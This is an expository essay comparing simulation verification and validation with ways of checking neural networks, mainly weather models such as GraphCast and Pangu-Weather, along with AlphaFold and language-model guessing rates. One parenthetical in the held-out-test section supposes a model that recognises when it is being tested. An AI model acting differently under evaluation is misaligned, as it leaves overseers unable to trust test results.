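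Suppose the requirement is that $z$ never exceeds 3. The bound of 4 is too loose to prove this, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as $x_2$ negative and $x_2$ non-negative. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of −3 to 3 in both cases, which completes the proof. Better methods track the connections between nodes and need fewer splits, but verification is NP-complete for networks that use the common ReLU function, and the number of splits grows exponentially in the worst case.

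Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 nodes, which has more than a billion weights. This took about 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor, or half as much on each of two. GraphCast has far fewer weights, but it has many layers and hundreds of millions of input values, and bounds can become much looser as layers are added. With one memory-saving method, the lower bound was about 6 below the standard method's bound for a four-layer network and 792 below it for a six-layer network. Both bounds were valid, but the second would be useless for most purposes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did, however, complete a full proof for a larger image classifier, a residual network from the 2024 round of an annual verification competition.

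Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a working network rounds its calculations, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could present a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to satisfy the original conditions exactly, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

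A proof that a weather model never predicts, for example, negative humidity from any plausible starting state would be valuable. Sensitivity bounds seem less likely to help. It is desirable for an image classifier's output to be stable under small input changes, but a weather network might meet such a requirement because it underestimates the butterfly effect, the growth of small differences in the starting state. Forecasters most want the forecast to be right, but they can't write that as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs alone.

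### When an equation is known

Some learned models do have a governing equation. Developers train a physics-informed neural network, for example, to make the residual small, which is what remains when they substitute the network's output into the equation. An exact solution has zero residual everywhere, so it seems natural to prefer the network with the smaller residual.

Musah's experiments show how this can go wrong. One test used the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, written in terms of a speed $u$ and its slope $v$. Musah trained pairs of networks that differed only in how they handled $v$. In one network, $v$ was the slope of $u$ by construction. In the other, $v$ was a separate output, with a small training penalty for differing from the slope. The second network could reduce the main residual by choosing a $v$ that was not the slope of $u$. In 30 of 32 pairs, it had the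 smaller residual while violating the definition of $v$. The same happened in 23 of 32 pairs with another equation.

The penalty in these experiments had a weight of only one thousandth, so the frequencies are weak evidence about networks trained with stronger penalties. Even so, Musah's proposal to check each defining relation and boundary condition separately, and compare residuals only among the networks that pass, is sensible.

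Even that is not enough if developers have built the expected answer into the training. Musah pulled one network toward a pattern of four vortices and measured its enstrophy, the total squared vorticity, as 0.601. Removing the force that was supposed to drive the flow only lowered the enstrophy to 0.569, so the developer's assumption had produced most of the pattern, yet both versions passed every check.

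### Standards for machine learning

Engineers have few agreed rules for deciding which of these tests a learned model needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for verifying and validating simulations of solids, fluids and medical devices. Its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page also lists a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but none of the standards in its March brochure (ASME, 2026) is specifically about machine learning. The subcommittee is still active and has a meeting in the program for ASME's May symposium (ASME, 2026).

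The subcommittee now gives priority to a framework for assessing credibility. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outlines a proposal in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. Kaizer treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven model, one about which people know more than the current data show. This seems a good description, because a manufactured solution depends on that extra knowledge. Other standards bodies are also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves specific methods to an appendix in its *Outline* of a possible standard for testing AI, partly because some of them are immature.

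### Checking the answer

For some tasks, people can check a model's answer without examining the model. If a network finds that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. The verification competition uses the same principle to settle disagreements between tools, because its organizers usually don't know whether a network has a given property. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organizers run the network on that input.

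Computer-checked proofs extend this to mathematics that would take people much longer to check. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026, and that it passed the proof checker Lean. Proofs in Lean are written in a formal language, and a small central program checks that each step follows from the axioms and definitions. Mathematicians have to trust that program, but they don't have to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

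They do have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are many-dimensional versions of polygons. It held that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the dimension $d$ and the number of facets $n$. If $\delta(P)$ is the largest number of edges that any such trip on polytope $P$ requires, a disproof must show that

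$$\text{for every polynomial } p \text{ there is a polytope } P \text{ with } \delta(P) > p(n,d)$$

If someone wrote "some polynomial" instead of "every polynomial", the statement would be trivial. The polynomial could be zero and the polytope a line segment, whose two ends are one edge apart. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof would be irrelevant to the conjecture.

Definitions can cause the same trouble. The original Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a $d$-dimensional polyhedron with $n$ facets are joined by a path of at most $n - d$ edges. Victor Klee and David Walkup disproved it for unbounded polyhedra in 1967, but the bounded case stayed open until Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. A careless definition that admitted unbounded polyhedra would have made the open problem look solved decades early. Someone who knows the subject therefore still has to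 read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

Software can sometimes be checked in this way too, if people can write down exactly what it should do. A specification for a sorting program, for example, must require the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. If it required only order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

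A weather forecast such as "The temperature at this station will be 12 °C at noon on Friday" can be as precise as a theorem, but nobody can check it until noon on Friday, when the forecast is no longer useful. Running a simulation would only produce another forecast to compare with the first. Even a perfect residual check would show only that the predicted weather was physically possible. Today's observations are consistent with many starting states, which can lead to different weather on Friday.

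## Error budgets in simulation and uncertainty estimates in neural networks

Forecasters can estimate in advance how far off a forecast is likely to be. Engineers do the same for simulations with an error budget, which lists the possible sources of error and the estimated size of each. Developers of learned models also attach error bars to their results, but derive them differently.

### The parts of the budget

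*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) traces the uncertainty in a simulation to its inputs, its numerical approximations and the form of the model, meaning all the assumptions made in choosing the equations. According to Virginia Tech's *Uncertainty Quantification*, each source needs its own treatment. Verification addresses numerical error, validation addresses the form of the model, and engineers vary uncertain inputs to see how the result changes.

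Numerical error has several causes. Discretization error, which comes from the grid and the time steps, is often the largest. Iteration error arises because many programs solve large sets of simultaneous equations by improving a guess until the changes are small, then stop. An engineer can check for it by letting the program run longer and seeing whether the answer changes. Rounding error arises because a computer stores each number to a limited number of digits, and an engineer can check for it by repeating the run with more digits. Coding mistakes also cause numerical error, but Roy and Oberkampf consider their effects extremely difficult to estimate, since programmers generally remove the mistakes they know about.

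Engineers disagree about how to combine these errors. Suppose the grid could shift a result by 0.03 and stopping the calculation early could shift it by 0.04. Some researchers treat numerical errors as random, so they add the squares and take the square root, which gives a total of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. Roy and Oberkampf reject this. A coarse grid produces the same error every time, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms high. Two such errors could shift the result in the same direction, so the cautious total is their sum, 0.07.

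### Three grids

Estimating discretization error is harder than checking a program against a manufactured solution, because the engineer no longer knows the exact answer. Richardson extrapolation gets around this by using the way the answer changes from grid to grid. Suppose the engineer with the new ship's hull computes its drag on three grids, halving the spacing each time, and gets 10.64, 10.16 and 10.04. If the error shrinks as $Ch^p$, as before, each result is roughly

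$$f(h) = f_0 + Ch^p$$

where $f_0$ is the drag that an infinitely fine grid would give. Subtracting one result from the next removes $f_0$, and dividing the two differences removes $C$, which leaves the observed order:

$$p = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{10.64-10.16}{10.16-10.04}\right)}{\ln 2} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 2} = 2$$

With an order of 2, each halving of the spacing divides the error by four. The last change, 0.12, was therefore three quarters of the error on the middle grid, and a third of 0.12 remains:

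$$f_0 \approx 10.04 - \frac{0.12}{2^2-1} = 10.00$$

Engineers usually report a slightly larger error than this 0.04. Patrick Roache proposed the grid convergence index in *Perspective* so that they would all report such studies in the same way. The index multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor, which NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, puts at 1.25 for three or more grids:

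$$1.25 \times \frac{0.12}{2^2-1} = 0.05$$

The index is normally expressed as a percentage of the computed value, here about 0.5% of 10.04. With only two grids, the engineer has to assume the order instead of measuring it, and the recommended factor rises to 3. If the method is second-order and the spacing is halved, that factor cancels the 3 in the denominator, so the index equals the difference between the two results.

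In the tutorial's example, the pressure recovered by an engine inlet came to 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successively finer grids. The observed order was 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2, which the tutorial attributes to factors such as stretched grid cells, shocks and the turbulence model. The extrapolated value was 0.97130, with an index of about 0.1%.

Almost any three results that approach a limit will produce some value of $p$, so the calculation can look sound when it isn't. Phillips and Roy (2014) point out that Richardson extrapolation is accurate only when the grids are already fine enough. The ship engineer can test this by running a fourth grid, which should give a drag of 10.01.

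The method is hard to apply to a weather simulation. Modelers often retune the cloud formulas when they change the grid, so the three runs would approximate different equations. Winsberg observed that modelers also sometimes choose equations to cancel some of the grid's errors. In that case, a finer grid could make the forecast worse by removing one of two offsetting errors.

### Inputs and missing physics

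A drag of 10.00 would be the right answer to the equations for one set of inputs, but the engineer doesn't know all the inputs exactly. The water temperature varies along the ship's route, and records show how often each temperature occurs. The roughness of the finished hull may have a single value that nobody has measured yet. Roy and Oberkampf call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from variation, as with the temperature, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge, as with the roughness. They describe aleatory inputs with a probability distribution and epistemic ones with an interval, without assuming that any value in the interval is more likely than another. (Machine-learning researchers usually write "aleatoric" instead of "aleatory".)

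To combine the two, the engineer can fix the roughness at one value, run the simulation for many temperatures drawn from the records, then repeat for other roughness values. The drag might exceed 11 on 2% of days for the smoothest plausible hull and on 9% for the roughest, so the engineer would report a range of 2% to 9%. A Bayesian would instead assign probabilities to the roughness values and report a single figure, which is easier to use but depends on probabilities for which there may be little evidence. Either method can take anywhere from tens to hundreds of thousands of runs.

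Model-form error is the hardest part of the budget to bound, because engineers can't find out what a set of equations leaves out by computing with those equations. They have to compare the simulation with experiments. Roy and Oberkampf measure the disagreement wherever there are data, fit a trend to it, and extrapolate the trend to the conditions of interest, with an interval that allows for the uncertainty of the extrapolation. If towing tests of a model hull showed the simulated drag to be 2% low at 10 knots and 3% low at 15 knots, the trend would suggest that it is about 4% low at 20 knots.

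Extending the trend from slower speeds works only if no new physical effect appears at 20 knots. If the propeller began to form vapor bubbles there, the trend would not show it. Roy and Oberkampf name similar cases that modelers find difficult to identify, such as damage to the system, a hostile environment, or a complete system with data only on its parts.

Engineers can use an itemized error budget to decide which source of uncertainty to work on. If the grid contributes 0.05 to the uncertainty in the drag and the turbulence model contributes 0.5, a finer grid would cost money but do little to reduce the total.

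### How networks get error bars

An ordinary neural network gives a single answer or, if it is a classifier, a score for each class that looks like a probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that these scores are not guaranteed to be reliable, because the network may have overfitted its training data. Developers have several ways to get better uncertainty estimates.

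One is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights, which gives a deep ensemble. In the usual version each of the $M$ networks predicts both a value $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the variance of the combined forecast is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average prediction. If three networks predict 10, 12 and 14 °C, each with a variance of 1, the average is 12 °C. The disagreement adds $(4+0+4)/3 \approx 2.7$ to the variance, for a total of 3.7 and a standard deviation of about 1.9 °C. The disagreement usually grows when the input is unlike the training data, though it doesn't have to. Networks that all learned from ERA5 could agree closely on a typhoon's strength and all be too low.

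A Bayesian approach would consider every possible setting of the weights and count each in proportion to its probability given the training data, but nobody can do this exactly with millions of weights. A common shortcut is to switch off a random selection of nodes, make the forecast, and repeat with other selections. In a similar Bayesian calculation for viscosity, the engineer could use measurements to justify the starting probabilities. Nobody has comparable grounds for saying what one of GraphCast's weights is likely to be before training, so developers generally choose those probabilities for convenience.

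Generative models produce many possible outcomes directly. GenCast, which Google DeepMind developed after GraphCast, starts from random noise and refines it into a possible next weather state, and different noise leads to different weather. ECMWF trains the ensemble version of AIFS with a score that rewards a good spread, the continuous ranked probability score. In its basic form this is

$$E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

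where $y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and lower is better. Suppose the temperature will be either 10 or 20 °C, with equal chances, depending on where a front stops. A forecast of 15 °C, the average that squared error favors, always scores 5. An ensemble split evenly between 10 and 20 scores $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$, so training no longer favors the blur. Running an ordinary learned model from many slightly different starting states is a weaker substitute, because such models can understate how fast small errors grow.

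Developers can check the calibration of a model's probabilities, however they were produced. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 80% of the days when they give an 80% chance of rain. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that many modern image classifiers were overconfident, and that a simple correction worked well. A classifier turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so two classes with scores of 4 and 0 get 98% and 2%. The correction is to divide all the scores by the same number first. Dividing by 2, for instance, gives 88% and 12%. This doesn't change the ranking of the classes. Developers choose the divisor that works best on examples kept out of training.

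A forecast can be well calibrated and still useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A model can also be calibrated over all its forecasts and still be overconfident about a rare kind of event, such as tropical cyclones.

### A guarantee from 99 past cases

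Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a range with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a network predicts noon temperatures, and a forecaster wants ranges that contain the true temperature 90% of the time. The forecaster runs the network on 99 past cases it was not trained on, sorts the errors by size, and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 2.3 °C, a forecast of 12 °C becomes a range of 9.7 to 14.3 °C.

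The reasoning assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of errors. The range contains the true temperature if the new error takes one of the first 90 places, so with no ties the probability is exactly 90%.

For $n$ past cases and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, Angelopoulos and Bates take the error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Without ties, the coverage, which is the probability that the range contains the truth, then satisfies

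$$1-\alpha \le \text{coverage} \le 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 99 cases and a 90% target, these limits are 90% and 91%. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly. If it predicted 10 °C every day, the 90th smallest error might be 14 °C, and a range from −4 to 24 °C would still contain the true temperature 90% of the time. A bad model gives wide ranges, so readers can see that its predictions are poor.

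The 90% coverage is an average over the possible sets of past cases, and a particular set may by chance be unusually easy. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, for continuous errors, the coverage achieved with a given set follows a beta distribution. With 99 cases, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a forecaster could easily have 87% coverage without knowing it. With 999 cases, it is about 1 point.

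The 90% success rate also averages over kinds of weather. If nine days in ten are calm and the ranges contain the actual outcome on 96% of those, they could contain it on only 36% of stormy days and still reach 90% overall. Forecasters need the ranges mostly on stormy days. They can calibrate storms separately, but then they have fewer past cases to use.

### When the new case is different

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for weather, since the climate changes and so do the instruments. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a limit on the damage. Let $P$ be the distribution that produced the old cases and $Q$ the one that produces the new case. The total variation distance between them, $D_{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. "The error is no larger than 2.3 °C"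 is an event, so its probability can't change by more than that distance. The same holds for any other cutoff, which means that

$$\text{coverage under } Q \ge 1-\alpha-D_{TV}(P,Q)$$

Suppose 30% of the old days were wet and 45% of the new days are, but wet days and dry days each behave as they did before. The distance is 0.15, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 75%. Actual coverage may not fall that far, and it would rise if the network were better at predicting wet days than dry ones.

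The forecaster rarely knows the distance between the two distributions. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without the formulas for both, and propose other limits that can be computed from samples. One version for classifiers needs new inputs but not their correct answers, though the limit can be loose without more knowledge of what has changed. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a method that gives more weight to recent cases. If each day counts 1% less than the day after it, a case from 100 days ago has about 37% of the weight of today's. The loss of coverage is small if conditions drift slowly, or if enough time has passed since a sudden change. Just after a sudden change, when an error bar matters most, there is little data from the new conditions.

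### Comparing the budgets

Rounding and uncertain inputs are the parts of a simulation's budget that carry over best to a learned model.

| Source of error | Simulation | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Discretization | Refine the grid and extrapolate | No equations for a finer grid to approach |
| Iteration | Run the solver longer | Training longer may make new forecasts worse |
| Rounding | Repeat with more digits | Repeat with more digits |
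| Inputs | Vary them and rerun | Vary them and rerun, if the network responds realistically |
| Parameters | Vary them within measured or plausible ranges | Train several networks and compare |
| Model form | Compare with experiments and extrapolate | Compare with cases kept out of training |

A developer could imitate Richardson extrapolation by training on a quarter, half and all of the data and extending the trend in the error. But without a theoretical rate of convergence, the developer couldn't tell a reliable trend from a lucky one. The extrapolation would also estimate only the error that the training recipe would reach with unlimited data of the same kind, so the developer could infer little from it about the error on data of another kind.

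The rest of the network's error budget tends to be a single number. If the forecasts miss by 2 °C on average, the cause could be too little data, a poor choice of inputs, a mistake in the code or weather that nobody could have predicted. Ensembles are supposed to separate some of these causes. Researchers often use the term aleatoric uncertainty for the average predicted variance in the ensemble formula, which more data can't reduce. They call the variance from disagreement among the members epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce.

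The division between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is open to dispute even for simulations, because the classification depends on the question. Roy and Oberkampf give the example of a factory that makes parts about half a meter long. Uncertainty about the length of the next part off the line is aleatory, but a particular part on the table has a fixed length that someone could measure, so uncertainty about it is epistemic.

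For a network, the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the inputs. If a network receives temperature but not humidity, the effects of humidity will be counted as aleatoric, or supposedly irreducible, uncertainty, even though adding a humidity sensor would remove some of it. The epistemic estimate is no more reliable, because disagreement between networks measures only how much the results of one training recipe vary. If the recipe always leads to the same mistake, the estimate will be small even when the true epistemic uncertainty is large. It seems better to treat the two numbers as rough diagnostics than as measurements of two different things.

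The more important difference is the source of the evidence. The ship engineer can calculate a grid convergence index for an unbuilt hull by running the equations for that hull. A network's error bar for the same hull comes from its record on earlier hulls. Calibration adjusts probabilities to match past frequencies, conformal prediction reuses past errors, and the members of an ensemble disagree where past data leave the answer open. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that statistical guarantees of accuracy hold only for new cases from the same distribution. They mention that the COVID-19 virus mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A diagnostic network calibrated on the first wave could have kept reporting 90% confidence long after its accuracy had dropped.

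Simulations have no great advantage over neural networks in estimating model-form error, since engineers also estimate it from past experiments. But engineers often know in advance where a simulation's assumptions should fail, as with Newton's law of viscosity.

### AlphaFold's confidence score

An error bar learned from past data can still be very useful. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives each residue, or link in the protein chain, a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score predicts how well the local structure would agree with an experiment. Agreement is measured by calculating the percentage of distances from the residue to nearby atoms that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, then averaging the four percentages. During training, the developers compared AlphaFold's structures with experimental ones and trained part of the network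 to predict the result.

"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" (2021) reported a correlation of about 0.76 between predicted and actual accuracy scores on protein chains that were not in the training data. Biologists routinely treat regions with predicted scores above 90 as very reliable and disregard the detailed shape of regions below 50. Many of those low-scoring regions are disordered, meaning they have no fixed shape on their own, so a low score is often informative about the protein as well as the model.

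The known failures mostly involve things the score doesn't measure. It estimates only local accuracy, so two halves of a protein can each score above 90 while their positions relative to each other are wrong. AlphaFold provides a separate estimate for relative position. The score is also a poor guide to the effects of mutations, since changing a single residue can destabilize a real protein but barely alter the prediction. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold often predicts just one of them, with high confidence.

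The protein 4E-BP2 shows how past data can make AlphaFold's confidence score misleading. On its own the protein is disordered, but part of it folds into a helix when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold predicts the helix with high confidence even when the input contains no partner. Experimenters had solved the bound structure, which was available for training, whereas a disordered protein has no single structure to learn from. The high score correctly indicates that the prediction resembles a structure in the archive, but it would mislead a biologist who wants to know what the protein looks like alone in a cell.

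### When language models guess

A language model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they do so with a set of difficult factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{refusals to answer}}$$

This is a guessing rate, which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know" to questions it could not answer correctly.

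The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the October 2026 rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though only one model answered more of the questions correctly. Answering more questions correctly evidently doesn't make a model better at identifying the ones it can't answer.

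A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Multiplying each model's guessing rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly shows that Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions and Argon to about 2%. Per hundred questions, Carbon therefore gave ten more right answers and about three more wrong ones, so which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

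Artificial Analysis blames guessing partly on how people score tests. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 points, while a refusal scores zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so guessing raises the expected score only when $p$ is above one half. Developers can therefore probably change the rate of guessing a good deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy.

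## Validation by held-out scores and by tests of physical behavior

Comparing a model with observations doesn't require governing equations, so validation should carry over to learned models better than verification does. But engineers usually validate a simulation in layers, rather than only comparing its final output with the world. For the ship's hull, they might start with the friction of water along a flat plate, which they can measure precisely in a laboratory. They would then test the propeller on its own, a model hull in a towing tank, and finally a finished ship at sea, where measurements are few and disturbed by wind and waves. If the simulated ship is too slow, results from the earlier layers help the engineers decide whether to suspect the friction, the propeller or the way the two interact.

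Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, draw up such a hierarchy for a hypersonic cruise missile. They also separate validation from calibration. Engineers who study vibration often don't know how stiff the joints in a structure are, so they adjust the stiffness until the simulation matches a test. Oberkampf and colleagues call this calibration, though many of these engineers call it validation. This adjustment is a good way to estimate the stiffness, but the same test can't then show that the simulation is right.

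A tester can compare GraphCast's wind and temperature forecasts with observations separately, but can't separately test the parts of the model that produce them, because the same weights produce both. NeuralGCM is easier to test in parts because its solver and its network are distinct.

### Adequate for what?

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose rather than whether it is true, since most models contain assumptions known to be false. She defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who runs the model, how, and in what circumstances. In one of her examples, a program for predicting whether a hurricane's storm surge will exceed a dangerous height within 48 hours could be adequate for forecasters at the US National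 Hurricane Center but inadequate for someone who starts it from worse data.

Climate scientists already evaluate models this way, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*. Some models in CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models, predicted much more warming than decades of earlier research had. After further tests, scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming. They did not do this when estimating some other variables.

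Even for a fixed purpose, a match with observations can be weak evidence. In *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, Parker (2008) applied the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test to simulations. A test for an error is severe only if a model containing that error would probably fail it. A climate simulation tuned to twentieth-century temperatures would probably match them even if its clouds were badly wrong, so the match is not a severe test of the clouds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Parker's complaint that much model evaluation was "little more than side-by-side comparison" of output and data. She wanted an account of the standard types of error in simulations, with ways to look for each.

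### What a held-out score guarantees

The usual error in learned models is overfitting. A held-out test scores the network on examples kept out of training. This is a severe test for overfitting because a network that had only memorized its training data would do badly.

The held-out test also comes with a guarantee. Suppose the test consists of $n$ independent cases drawn at random from the cases of interest. Let $\hat p$ be the network's success rate in the test and $p$ its success rate over all such cases. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance of a misleading result:

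$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 cases, the chance that the two rates differ by 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee is as good for a huge network as for a straight line. (It does assume that the model behaves in the test as it will in use, which is safe for a weather model but less so for a model that can recognize a test.)

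This is close to what Parker calls direct testing, in which an evaluator tries the model on a sample of the uses that matter. She notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the sample's size and on whether it is random. A test sample for a weather model cannot be a random sample of all those uses, because it cannot include future weather, such as next winter's. The sample is also effectively smaller than its count suggests. Neighboring days have similar weather, so 365 daily forecasts amount to far fewer than 365 independent cases.

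The guarantee fails if information about the test cases reaches the network during training, which is called leakage. If developers picked test days at random from forty years of weather, the training data would include the days before and after most of them, and a network could score well by memorizing how a particular storm developed. GraphCast's developers avoided this by testing it only on years after its training data ended.

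Developers can also leak information by using the test set too often. If they tried 100 networks that guessed at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best network would probably get more than 60 right. They therefore need one set of examples for choosing between networks and a separate set, unused until the end, for the final score.

Reanalysis creates a subtler leak. ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later. A network that starts from that estimate therefore has a slight advantage over one forecasting in real time.

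Even without leakage, a held-out test is not severe for faults that the training and test data share, such as ERA5's poor typhoon intensities.

### Experiments with known answers

Researchers can look for other faults by giving a network a situation that never occurred but whose outcome physicists know. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* and expected the network to fail. Nothing in its training forced a disturbance to spread at a realistic speed, so they thought a change in one place would immediately affect the whole globe.

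They started from an average winter or summer atmosphere, $\bar{x}$, which is smoother than the weather on any real day. The network would normally change this state, so at each step they subtracted the change:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - [N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}] + f$$

Here $N$ is the network and $f$ is an optional push, such as extra heating. Without a push, an atmosphere that starts at $\bar{x}$ stays there, so any change must come from a disturbance the experimenters added.

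One experiment created an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere at about 40° north, without adjusting the winds to fit. Real air would flow toward the low and turn as the Earth rotated, until it circled the low. In Pangu-Weather's forecast, the wind caused by the low blew inward at about 5 meters per second after one hour and reached 10 after three. It turned clockwise throughout, and by six hours it blew almost along the lines of equal height. With the low on the equator, where the Earth's rotation has much less effect on the wind, the wind turned more slowly.

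In another experiment, a weak low in the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals below normal. With the humidity set to zero, even a strong low died away. The other two experiments also gave realistic results. Steady heating in the tropics produced the wave pattern known from theory, and a disturbance on the winter jet stream over the Pacific produced cyclones and fronts.

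These tests were fairly severe, since Hakim and Masanam expected failure and knew what it would look like. But they judged the results qualitatively and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model, so a network whose waves traveled somewhat too fast might have passed.

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) provides a more quantitative check, scoring ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020 on nine measures of physical consistency. The table gives three of these measures at day ten for the IFS's main forecast and four other models, including FuXi, a learned model from China. Water drift is the daily change in the atmosphere's total water, relative to the change in ERA5. Effective resolution is the wavelength at which the forecast has lost half of the wind energy it should have. Excess imbalance is how much worse the winds fit the pressure field than in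 ERA5.

| Model | Water drift (% per day) | Effective resolution (km) | Excess imbalance (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | −0.10 | 112 | 0.2 |
| NeuralGCM | +0.02 | 315 | −0.5 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | 505 | 1.8 |
| GraphCast | +0.18 | 1,127 | 2.1 |
| FuXi | no data | 3,128 | 28.8 |

GraphCast's effective resolution was 320 kilometers after twelve hours, so it lost most of its detail during the forecast. The simulation was also imperfect, losing water faster than NeuralGCM gained it.

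A good physical test has to allow for the irregularity of real weather. For example, air pressure nearly balances gravity, but ERA5 shows small departures from this balance. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had smaller departures than ERA5, probably because they had smoothed the weather, so a test that scored only closeness to balance would have rewarded that smoothing.

The choice of reference data can also change which model appears more accurate. When Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM seemed to predict the change of temperature with height better than the IFS. The IFS did better than both when they compared it with ECMWF's operational analysis instead.

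### The missing butterfly effect

Learned models consistently fail one physical test, which is whether they reproduce the stronger form of the butterfly effect that Edward Lorenz described in 1969. In this form, smaller disturbances grow faster.

This puts a limit on forecasting. Suppose an error the size of a large storm takes four days to ruin a forecast. An error half that size takes two days to grow into the first, one half as big again takes one day, and so on. However small the original error, the forecast will be ruined within

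$$4 + 2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots = 8 \text{ days}$$

If errors of every size grew at the same rate, there would be no such limit, and each tenfold improvement in the observations would add the same number of days.

To test whether a weather model reproduces the rapid growth of very small differences in the atmosphere, researchers run it from many slightly different starting states and measure how fast the winds diverge. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that very small differences grew much too slowly in Pangu-Weather, a learned model. They later found the same problem in learned models with quite different designs. In some models, rounding noise in the graphics processors produced what looked like rapid growth.

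In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer models designed to produce a realistic range of forecasts: GenCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, and the ensemble versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM. They compared 50 forecasts from each with ECMWF's ensemble of simulations. All the forecasts started on 26 June 2021, during strong storms over North America, and ran for five days.

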